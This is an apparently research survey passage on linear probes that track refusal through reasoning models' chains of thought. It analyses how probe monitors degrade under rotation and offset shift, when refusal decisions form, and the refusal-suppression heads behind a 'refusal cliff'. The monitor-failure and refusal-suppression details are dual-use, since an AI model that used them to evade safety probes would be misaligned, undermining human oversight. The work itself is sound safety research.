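A spam filter can fail a new user because they receive a different mix of mail, or because they want the newsletters that everyone else discards. The first case is called covariate shift, where the inputs change in frequency but any given input keeps its label. In the second case, the labels change. Ben-David and colleagues give another bound with a separate term for this, the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Among the kinds of drift described earlier, an offset shift is the kind of change that covariate shift produces, and a reversal is the most obvious sign that a direction's meaning has changed.

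Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that under pure covariate shift one optimal rule serves both domains, so $\lambda$ is negligible. For a linear probe, this also requires the shared rule to be linear. A nonlinear rule could separate the classes along one direction in prompt activations and another in reasoning activations, and no single linear probe would match it.

The distinction between covariate shift and a change in the labeling rule is hard to apply to a chain of thought. If a classifier can perfectly tell prompt activations from reasoning activations, no activation occurs in both places, so we can't compare its labels. Any change between the two positions can then be described as the same rule applied to different inputs, as long as the rule may be complicated enough. The usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target data,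 also fails because no prompt activation resembles the reasoning activations. For a linear probe, it is more useful to ask whether the same direction still separates the classes.

While a model writes its chain of thought, the harmfulness of the request stays fixed, but whether the model will refuse can change. This difference between properties of the prompt and properties of behaviour mattered when Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between models. They used 600 neutral sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activations to another's, then used it to transfer the probes. Difference-in-means probes for properties of the prompt, such as harmfulness, kept between 94% and 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three of the four main tasks. For sycophancy, where the label was whether the model changed its answer to please the user, AUROC fell from 0.78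 to 0.71. On all 300 prompts, they attribute 31% of that loss to the two models behaving differently and 69% to the probe direction. On a narrower set of shared prompts, nearly all of the loss came from the difference in behaviour.

### Two classes with round noise

Unlike the bound, a simple model gives numbers. Suppose that at the later position, both classes are normally distributed around their means with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $g$ be the distance between the two means, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between the old probe and the line joining the means. Along the probe, the means are $gc$ apart.

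Take one random positive example and one random negative example and subtract their scores. The difference is normally distributed with mean $gc$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the chance that the difference is above zero, which gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g\,c}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

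Accuracy also depends on the threshold. If the threshold was halfway between the averages and both classes then move by $b$ along the probe, then with equally large classes

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{gc}{2\sigma} + \frac{b}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{gc}{2\sigma} - \frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

The last column of this table assumes that someone resets the threshold at the new position so that 1% of negatives raise an alarm.

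| Distance $g$ | Cosine $c$ | Offset $b$ | AUROC | Accuracy at old threshold | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4\sigma$ | 1 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 95% |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 6% |
| $10\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 37% |
| $4\sigma$ | −0.2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.1% |
| $4\sigma$ | 1 | $2\sigma$ | 0.998 | 0.75 | 95% |

When two directions have a cosine of 0.2, the probe is nearly ruined if the classes are $4\sigma$ apart but still has an AUROC of 0.92 if they are $10\sigma$ apart. The cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the distance between the classes. Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a monitor limited to a 1% false-positive rate would miss most of the positives.

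The last row shows only an offset shift, so AUROC is unchanged. Both classes have moved up by $2\sigma$, which puts the average negative example on the old threshold, so half the negatives now raise an alarm. If the threshold had originally given 1% false alarms, the same shift would raise the rate to 37%.

### Uneven noise

Real activations scatter unevenly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the variance of its data was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Llorente-Saguer's results for small models also point to uneven noise. Under round noise, an AUROC of about 0.98 means that the classes are about $2.9\sigma$ apart, so a direction at a cosine of 0.3 should score about 0.73, well short of the 0.91 or more in those experiments. (The two results average over different sets of models, so the comparison is rough.)

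The general formula replaces $\sigma$ with the noise along the probe. If $\delta$ is the vector between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, a probe $w$ has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(w)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Suppose again that activations have two coordinates, and that the classes are 4 apart along the first, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A probe at $(0.2, 0.98)$ is nearly perpendicular to the gap between the classes, with a cosine of 0.2, but it still transfers with an AUROC of 0.994 if the noise along the second coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A probe at $(0.98, 0.2)$ is nearly parallel to the gap, with a cosine of 0.98, but it fails to transfer if that standard deviation is 25, because its AUROC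 is then only 0.71.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their image model. One set of probes had an average cosine of 0.97 to the true concept directions but classified only 70% of the target examples correctly, while another set with an average cosine of 0.57 classified 89% correctly. They measured accuracy rather than AUROC, so an offset shift could account for some of the difference.

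A better comparison weights the cosine by how much the target data vary in each direction:

$$\cos_{T}(u, v) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u \cdot x,\; v \cdot x)}{\mathrm{sd}(u \cdot x)\;\mathrm{sd}(v \cdot x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a random activation from the target data, with both classes pooled, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the invented example, the weighted cosine with the best probe for the target is 0.98 for the probe whose ordinary cosine was 0.2, and 0.40 for the probe whose ordinary cosine was 0.98. The weighted values are in line with the probes' AUROCs.

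*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested this on probes moved between datasets in three models, on subjects including truthfulness and gender. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. The paper also shows mathematically why the relation between weighted cosine and AUROC is nearly linear when the classes are balanced and well separated.

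The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining failed transfers than for predicting them, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled target data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The relation also accounted for only 79% of the variation, instead of 98%, when Ying and colleagues used a difference in means as the reference probe, which is how most refusal directions are computed.

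Uneven noise also affects which kind of probe to train. A learned probe gives more weight to coordinates with little noise at the prompt, which hurts its performance if those coordinates are noisy in the chain. Alpman and Altun saw this effect when they moved probes between models. Difference-in-means probes, which ignore the noise, matched or beat logistic probes on all four main tasks, with AUROCs of 0.97 against 0.91 for harmful requests. On questions about truthfulness, removing the last of the noise correction lowered AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on the new one from 0.81 to 0.82. The probe that performs best at the prompt may therefore not be the best one for the chain.

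### The same formula for probes moved between contexts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a proposition that resembles the calculation above. Train a probe to distinguish squares from circles using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones. Let $g$ be the distance between blue squares and blue circles, $\sigma$ the noise in blue shapes along the probe, and $c$ the cosine between the red and blue shape directions. If the scores are roughly normal,

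$$\text{error} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\,c}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The error is one half when the cosine is 0 and larger when it is negative. Because $\sigma$ is the noise along the probe, the formula allows for noise that differs by direction. A higher cosine therefore lowers the error only if $g$ and $\sigma$ stay the same.

The proposition assumes that the offset shift has been removed by re-centring the blue shapes on the midpoint between the two blue averages before scoring them. Finding that midpoint normally requires labels from the new context. For a monitor in a chain of thought, the average of all unlabelled activations could replace the midpoint if half the runs were harmful. But in ordinary traffic nearly all runs are harmless, so that average lies close to the harmless class.

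Yang, Saxe and Latham also tried raising the cosine in a language model, Gemma 4 E2B, by disabling the nonlinear step in one small network just before the activations they measured. The directions for all 18 bilingual concepts became better aligned between word pairs, but probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. Their contexts are colours and words, and they did not test token positions.

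### Rotation between models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested the round-noise formula directly on probes for harmful requests, but moved them between models rather than along a chain of thought. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applied it unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a chat model and the other was a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means further training on text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which safe requests use alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") and unsafe ones use the same words in their harmful sense.

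Tsatsos measured this rotation between models at the same place in the text, averaging activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. No model wrote any reasoning, so the results show how a rotation of a given size affects a probe, but not how far a direction rotates along a chain.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Compared with the same probe on its base model, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

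We should expect the old probe to still work after a 35-degree rotation. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so if the noise is equal in all directions, the probe should keep 82% of the separation between the classes. For the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930. A 35-degree rotation should lower that to about 0.886, and the old probe scored 0.897. This test gives little evidence about how well a probe would work at a cosine of 0.2.

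Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores. The pattern comes from only four models, and the chat models did not show it consistently.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". These rotated about as much under distillation as the safety directions did. A study of token positions would need the same control, because if a refusal direction rotated by 35 degrees along a chain, unrelated directions might rotate just as much.

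The thresholds transferred badly between datasets, even on the same model. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores. Changing the model also had an effect: at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although AUROC barely changed. An offset shift would produce this pattern.

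Alpman and Altun came closer to testing a change of position. They applied probes trained on short prompts at the end of documents about 4,000 tokens long, to detect hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. Even with the model unchanged, the probes' AUROC was only 0.77, compared with 0.84 for a classifier that used word counts. They did not establish why the AUROC was low, and the model was reading someone else's text rather than writing its own.

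## When in the reasoning the decision to refuse is made

A probe applied at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so it gives every run on that prompt the same score, even if half the runs end in refusal and half in compliance. The more often runs on the same prompt end differently, the less accurately this probe can predict the final answer. A probe applied later in the chain can predict better only once the runs have started to diverge.

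### Five chains per prompt, five answers per chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this in four open reasoning models. For each of 2,446 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, they sampled five chains of thought from each model and five answers from each chain. A language model then scored every answer from 0 (flat refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

For each prompt, they computed the standard deviation of all the scores together and the standard deviation within each chain. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer after one chain scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The overall standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard deviation within each chain is 0, so the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model happens to write. These are the averages over all prompts:

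| Model | Mean compliance | Spread with only the prompt fixed | Spread with the chain fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first three models learned to reason by imitating larger ones. GPT-OSS-20B went through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about safety policies. Its answer is almost fully determined once it has written its chain of thought. In the two DeepSeek models, about half the spread in scores remains at that point, so the same finished chain can lead to different answers. Some of the remaining spread may come from differences in how detailed the compliant answers are, because the score also reflects detail.

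Part of the drop comes from comparing the spread in groups of 5 answers with the spread in groups of 25. If 24 answers refuse and one complies, the overall spread is 0.196 and the average spread within a chain is 0.08, whichever chain the odd answer came from. This is a 59% drop even if the chain has no influence on the answer. For a prompt with evenly split answers, the same effect is only about 12%. This makes the averages for the three distilled models weaker evidence than they look, but the effect is far too small to explain the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

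Individual prompts give better evidence for the distilled models. When asked for a fake news story meant to cause panic, the distilled Llama model refused every time after two of its five chains of thought and complied almost completely after the other three.

A small spread, however, doesn't show that the model decided before it began reasoning. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could decide during its reasoning and still reach the same decision every time.

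### Cutting the chain after each sentence

To find where the decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 32 prompts for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B on which the chain clearly mattered, with an overall spread of at least 0.43 and a spread within chains of at most 0.03. They truncated each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times from each cut. If the ten answers vary a lot, the outcome is still open at that cut.

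In the distilled Llama model, the spread collapsed early, often after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it shrank gradually over the whole chain. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't show that distillation caused the difference.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then forced the distilled model to begin with particular sentences. On a request about identity theft, it complied almost completely (mean score 0.98) when it began by "trying to figure out how someone might" do this, but refused all 15 times when it began by noting that someone was asking it how. The pattern recurs in their other examples. Openings that reported what someone was asking for had mean scores of 0.07 or lower, while openings that took on the task as the model's own often led to compliance, with scores as high as 0.99. The sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen model distilled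 from the same teacher.

On such prompts, whether the model refuses depends on a random choice between opening sentences that mean nearly the same thing. The end-of-prompt activations determine how likely each opening is, so a perfect probe of them could recover the odds of refusal but could not predict whether the model will refuse in a given run.

### An outcome nearly fixed after a fifth of the reasoning

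Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They studied Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and several thousand harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. A linear probe on the first token of the chain predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A control using only that token's identity performed near chance in most models. Separate probes trained along the prompt predicted refusal weakly over most of it and much better at the last few positions.

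They also cut chains, but by length. For each prompt they sampled eight chains, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If a fraction $q$ of the eight are refusals, their measure is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Eight fair coin flips would give 0.875 on average. All four models were already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and the value fell further at later cuts.

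In another test, they compared 32 answers per prompt with reasoning switched on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Because the test compares reasoning with no reasoning, it does not directly show how often a model changes its decision partway through a chain of thought. Individual answers to a prompt can also vary a lot without changing the majority outcome. For example, a prompt that draws 60% refusals in both settings counts as unchanged.

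In a finer test, Ri and colleagues used three language models to label each sentence in the chains as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains contained a swing between refusal and compliance. The researchers then sampled 100 final answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. The share of refusals did not change significantly for 71% to 92% of swings. About three quarters of all swings occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

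The remaining swings occurred 0.09 to 0.19 times per chain, or roughly once every five to eleven chains, and nearly all of them moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. A refusal probe whose score changed at one of these swings would be working correctly.

### A dip in the middle of the chain

Ri and colleagues also measured how well refusing and complying chains separate at each point. With $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ for the two average activations and $\Sigma$ for the scatter within the classes, their measure is

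$$J = \frac{\lVert \mu_R - \mu_C \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}.$$

In all nine models plotted, $J$ is high at the first token of the chain, drops through the middle and rises again at the end.

This looks like fading, but $J$ could also fall because the chains become more varied. Its denominator sums the scatter in every direction, including the many unrelated to refusal. Chains probably begin with similar words and then diverge, which would increase the total scatter in the middle and lower $J$ even if the classes stayed just as far apart. Only noise along a probe's own direction affects its scores, so a low $J$ does not show that a refusal probe would fail there.

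### Why both results can be true

An outcome that is fixed by the 20% mark of the chain of thought may still have been undecided at the end of the prompt. In a chain of 50 sentences, that mark comes after the tenth sentence, and the distilled Llama model often settles on its answer in the first.

The two studies also used different prompts. GPT-OSS-20B appears in both, and its average spread over all of Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompts was only 0.045. At most about a tenth of those prompts can therefore have reached the spread of 0.43 required for the sentence-by-sentence experiment, and the gradual decline was measured only on prompts from this minority. Ri and colleagues' averages are consistent with a similar minority. If a fifth of their cut chains were still equally likely to end in refusal or compliance, and the continuations of each remaining chain all agreed, their measure would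 be 0.175.

The two experiments also appear to differ in what happens after the cut. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, whereas Ri and colleagues describe sampling final responses directly from the shortened chain. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a paper on when a model should stop reasoning, distinguishes the answer a model would give if stopped now from the one it will eventually give. Suppose a chain would always lead to compliance if stopped at 20% and always to refusal if stopped at 60%. The variance would be zero at both cuts, even though the outcome had reversed. Low variance therefore shows that a model has a definite answer at that point, but that answer can still reverse later. The small number of effective swings suggests that such reversals are uncommon.

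The two studies suggest that for most prompts, whether the model will refuse is predictable by the time the reasoning begins. For a minority, the outcome depends on the reasoning the model generates, and it is settled within a sentence in one model and over much of the chain in another. The size of that minority depends on the model and on how many borderline prompts the researchers include.

### A drop in the refusal signal at the first generated token

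If the first sentence can decide the outcome, it makes sense to look for a change in the activations at the first token. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They obtained refusal vectors from the chat models by disabling attention heads that contribute to refusal and recording how the activations changed. They then projected both sets of models' activations onto these vectors, token by token.

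On harmful prompts, the two kinds of model stayed fairly close until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's projection fell sharply while the chat model's stayed high. The gap between them widened by 189% of the average size of the projections for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, by 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and by 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Yang, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of refusal that leads to unsafe answers. (In a different experiment, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a drop at the other end of the chain.)

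The drop is weak evidence that the model has decided to comply. The distilled models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even in runs that end in refusal, whereas a chat model that refuses usually starts its reply with "I'm sorry". The comparison is therefore between a model writing a refusal and one writing a filler word. The distilled Llama model's projection also dropped on harmless prompts. If refusing and complying runs drop by about the same amount, the drop is only an offset shift, and a probe whose threshold was set at the end of the prompt would classify every chain as compliant at its first token. Testing this requires comparing refusing and complying runs within one model, but the published measure compares different models.

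Intervening at the first token reduced unsafe answers. On a set of harmful requests, the distilled Llama model gave unsafe answers 37% of the time. This fell to 4% when Yang, Yu and colleagues forced it to begin with the word "Safety", and to 7% when they added the refusal vectors at the first generated token only. For the smaller Qwen model, unsafe answers fell from 49% to 20% with the forced word and to 15% with the vectors.

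These results fit the experiments with opening sentences. However, the model would hardly ever begin with "Safety" on its own, so the results show that the beginning of the chain can change the outcome, but not how often it does in normal use. Some of the effect may also come from the model becoming more likely to refuse prompts in general. When Ri and colleagues began Olmo's chains with "Let's think about safety first", its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 71% to 31%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21% to 49%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same sentence lowered compliance with harmful prompts only from 26.5% to 22.5%.

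A small study of medical models distinguishes between detecting an unsafe request and deciding to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated activations into words and looked for signs of concern about safety. These signs appeared while the model was reading the request for 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it went on to refuse, and for none of the 20 harmless ones. They also appeared for unsafe requests that the model complied with. Signs of an intention to refuse were largely absent until the model started its answer. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal in chat models. A direction taken from the prompt may work throughout the chain because it tracks the harmfulness of the request, which doesn't change. It may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will answer.

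### Predicting ordinary answers before the reasoning starts

Researchers have also tried to predict decisions other than refusal before the reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five chat models to reason step by step through yes-or-no questions. They trained difference-in-means probes at the last token before the reasoning to predict the final answer. AUROC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for the plausibility of statements about sport. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which reasoning helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The lower scores on this task make sense, because a probe can't read an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet.

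An answer that forms early can still change. On the anachronism questions, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 14% of the answers, but replacing it with reasoning that implied the wrong answer changed between 52% and 78%. Refusal may be similar, since Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond a Single Direction*, reversed far more refusals when the model rewrote its chain of thought under steering than when the original chain stayed in place.

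The results for chat models only partly hold for reasoning models. In GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues' probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9, steering along its direction had a negligible effect compared with a random direction. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they have written. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success predicting and steering reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could sometimes predict the decision before the chain began, and steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test.

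### Performed and real deliberation

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed predictions along the chain in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. They predicted the model's final multiple-choice answer at each point in three ways:

- an attention probe, which learns to weigh and combine the activations of all tokens so far;
- a forced answer, which makes the model choose immediately;
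- a second language model that reads only the text of the chain.

They call reasoning performative when the first two methods can predict the answer well before a reader of the text can. They measure this gap by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader improve. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were closer, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and rose steeply only in the second half of the chain.

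In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident throughout. These chains had fewer than half as many instances of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step as the others. In one of the other chains, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. It first leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe predicted the same answer. At step 38 the text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A probe reading from the prompt would have given the wrong final answer, although it would have matched the model's state at the time.

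Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models typically switch abruptly from changeable guesses to a stable answer, often within a single step and well before the chain ends. If these switches happen at different points in different chains, the average over many chains would change gradually. This could partly explain the slow decline in the refusal experiments on GPT-OSS-20B.

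*Reasoning Theater* also reports a result that bears more directly on fixed directions. Linear probes that read one token at a time did little better than guessing when they had to work at any position. According to a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, the best linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the best attention probe reached 87.98%. The answer was present somewhere in the activations so far, but usually not in a form that a single linear probe could read from an arbitrary token. The direction might rotate along the chain, or only certain tokens might carry the answer. A choice among the letters A to D may also be harder to detect this way than a tendency to refuse, so the result is a reason for caution about refusal probes but not direct evidence against them.

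### Why a high AUROC can hide the borderline prompts

Suppose that 40 of 100 prompts always lead to refusal, 40 always lead to compliance, and 20 are equally likely to lead to either. The best possible probe at the end of the prompt would assign each prompt its exact probability of refusal. It would have an AUROC of 0.98 and predict 90% of outcomes correctly, but do no better than chance on the 20 borderline prompts. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.95 at the start of the reasoning even if it does no better than chance on the runs where the reasoning determines the outcome.

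On the 80 clear-cut prompts, a reading taken at the prompt can correctly predict the final answer because the decision doesn't change during the chain of thought. This is useful for a monitor, but it is weak evidence about whether the direction still works at token 1,000, because the prediction doesn't require reading it there. On the borderline prompts, the same reading mispredicts about half of the final answers, and it would do so even if the refusal direction never rotated.

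An experiment on drift should therefore include runs that share a prompt but end differently, like those Yamaguchi and colleagues collected. A probe at the end of the prompt has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on such runs, because their activations are identical. If the same direction separates them later in the chain, the difference must come from what the model has written since, not from the harmfulness of the request.

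## Reading refusal token by token with one fixed probe

One simple way to track refusal through a chain of thought is to train a single probe and apply it unchanged at every token. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) did this with open reasoning models, some distilled from larger models and some trained with reinforcement learning. They concluded that many of the models that answer harmful requests do identify the harm, and that their tendency to refuse lasts for most of the reasoning but disappears in the last few tokens before the answer.

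For each training example, Yin and colleagues gave the model a prompt, its chain of thought and the end-of-thinking tokens, and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token. The refusals came from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. An answer counted as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in its first 32 tokens. The other class was harmless prompts with compliant answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations. A logistic probe trained on 256 examples classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly, and they report that it also generalised to JailbreakBench, a different set of harmful requests.

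They call the probe's output, a probability between 0 and 1, the refusal score. They computed it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and rescaled token positions to a scale of 0 to 100 because chains differ in length.

### The plateau, the cliff and the attention heads

In models that do badly on safety tests, the refusal score on harmful prompts climbs gradually, plateaus, and then falls abruptly at the end-of-thinking tokens. The plateau is about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. The fall, which Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff, is larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking models show little or no fall, and scores in such models sometimes rise at the end. Harmless prompts don't produce a cliff either, even though their reasoning ends with the same tokens.

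The next step was to find the parts of the model that cause the fall. An attention head is one of several units in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so the probe can score that vector alone:

$$s_{i,h} = w \cdot \Delta x_{i,h} + b.$$

Here $\Delta x_{i,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $i$ adds at the position of the cliff, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. The offset is the same for every head, so only the differences between heads matter. A small number of heads, mainly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Yin and colleagues named them refusal suppression heads.

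They then set these heads' outputs to zero and rescaled the activations so that the model could still write normally. Removing about 3% of the heads brought harmful answers below 10% on both JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, which includes prompts written to get around refusals. The intact Qwen-7B and Llama-8B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench prompts, and to 38% and 19% of WildJailbreak prompts. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token.

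The size of the drop from plateau to final score was also useful for choosing safety training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 6%, compared with between 1% and 2.5% after training on the full set. These results don't show that the plateau matters, because if it is nearly the same for every harmful prompt, the largest drops belong to the prompts with the lowest final scores.

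### The plateau depends on position transfer

The probe was trained on activations at the last end-of-thinking token, which is at the bottom of the cliff, so the unusual activations of template tokens are an unlikely reason for the low score there. The plateau scores do depend on the probe transferring to new positions, because its training data included no activations from the middle of a chain. An offset shift between positions could therefore explain some of the fall by making the plateau scores too high.

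A low final score is unsurprising when the model is about to comply. The model computes the next word from the last layer's activation, and after the last end-of-thinking token, that word is the first word of the answer. The training labels also depend on how the answer opens, so the probe can do well by detecting that the model is about to write "I'm sorry". In the middle of the chain, the next word is another word of reasoning, and it isn't clear what the probe measures there.

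The next word can dominate activations in the last layers. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues took a distilled model's activations just before the first generated token and translated them into words. In the final layer, "Okay" and "Alright" shared nearly all the probability. The deep layers suppressed typical refusal words whether the model later refused or complied.

The refusal score may not be an accurate probability even at the position where the probe was trained. A probability that more than doubles must start below one half. But the two distilled models gave harmful answers to only about a third of the JailbreakBench prompts, and Yin and colleagues treat the other two thirds as roughly the refusal rate. If these are the models whose score doubled, the score was too low to begin with, possibly because the models often decline without a stock phrase.

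### A cliff without a change of decision

The probe's two classes differ in topic as well as in refusal. Every refusal in the training data is a response to a harmful instruction, and every other example is harmless. Training therefore can't separate the harmfulness of a request from the intention to refuse it, although chat models encode the two separately at the end of the prompt. The test on JailbreakBench would help separate them only if it included harmful requests that the model answered.

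An invented example shows how this could produce a plateau and a cliff. Suppose each activation is two numbers, the first for harmfulness and the second for refusal. At the last end-of-thinking token, refused harmful requests average $(1, 2)$ and answered harmless ones average $(-1, -2)$. If both numbers have a noise variance of 2, the best logistic probe has weights $(1, 2)$ and no offset. Now suppose the harmfulness number is 7 while the model reasons about a dangerous subject, and the refusal number never changes during a run.

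| Run | Weighted sum, middle | Weighted sum, end | Refusal score, middle | Refusal score, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, model complies | 3 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Harmful request, model refuses | 11 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Harmless request, model answers | −5 | −5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Only the run that complies with a harmful request has a cliff, although none of the three runs changes its decision. The weighted sum falls by 6 in both runs on harmful requests, which is an offset shift. In the refusing run, the fall barely changes the probability because sums of 11 and 5 both give a value close to 1.

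Well-aligned models and harmless prompts show no cliff, even though they share the template tokens. The example reproduces both observations, which makes them weaker evidence against the offset-shift objection. But the example doesn't explain why the score rises at the end in some well-aligned models, and no published measurement shows that harmfulness changes along a chain by as much as the example assumes. An easy test would be to plot the weighted sum instead of the probability. If all harmful prompts undergo the same shift, the sum should fall in well-aligned models too.

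### What removing the heads can show

Removing the heads raised the probe's refusal score and also changed the model's answers. The change in answers is good evidence that the low final score is related to behaviour. The higher score is weak evidence by itself, because Yin and colleagues used the same probe to choose the heads.

The intervention doesn't establish what the plateau measures, because removing the heads should increase refusals under either of two explanations. The plateau could reflect a tendency to refuse that the heads suppress at the end. It could also reflect recognition of harm without any tendency to refuse, with the heads pushing the model towards compliance.

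The intervention also does not show that the decision changes at the cliff. The published formula scales a head's output over the whole sequence, so the intervention may also change the chain of thought, which could then change the answer. A more precise test would keep the original chain and disable the heads only at the end-of-thinking tokens.

Removing the same number of random heads would show whether these particular heads matter, and testing harmless prompts would show whether the model has become more likely to refuse everything. Yin and colleagues describe neither control for this experiment, though they acknowledge that removing heads can harm the model's performance in other areas. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate evidence that particular heads matter, linking refusal during generation to certain attention heads that diverge from the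 chain-of-thought tokens.

### Stopping the reasoning early

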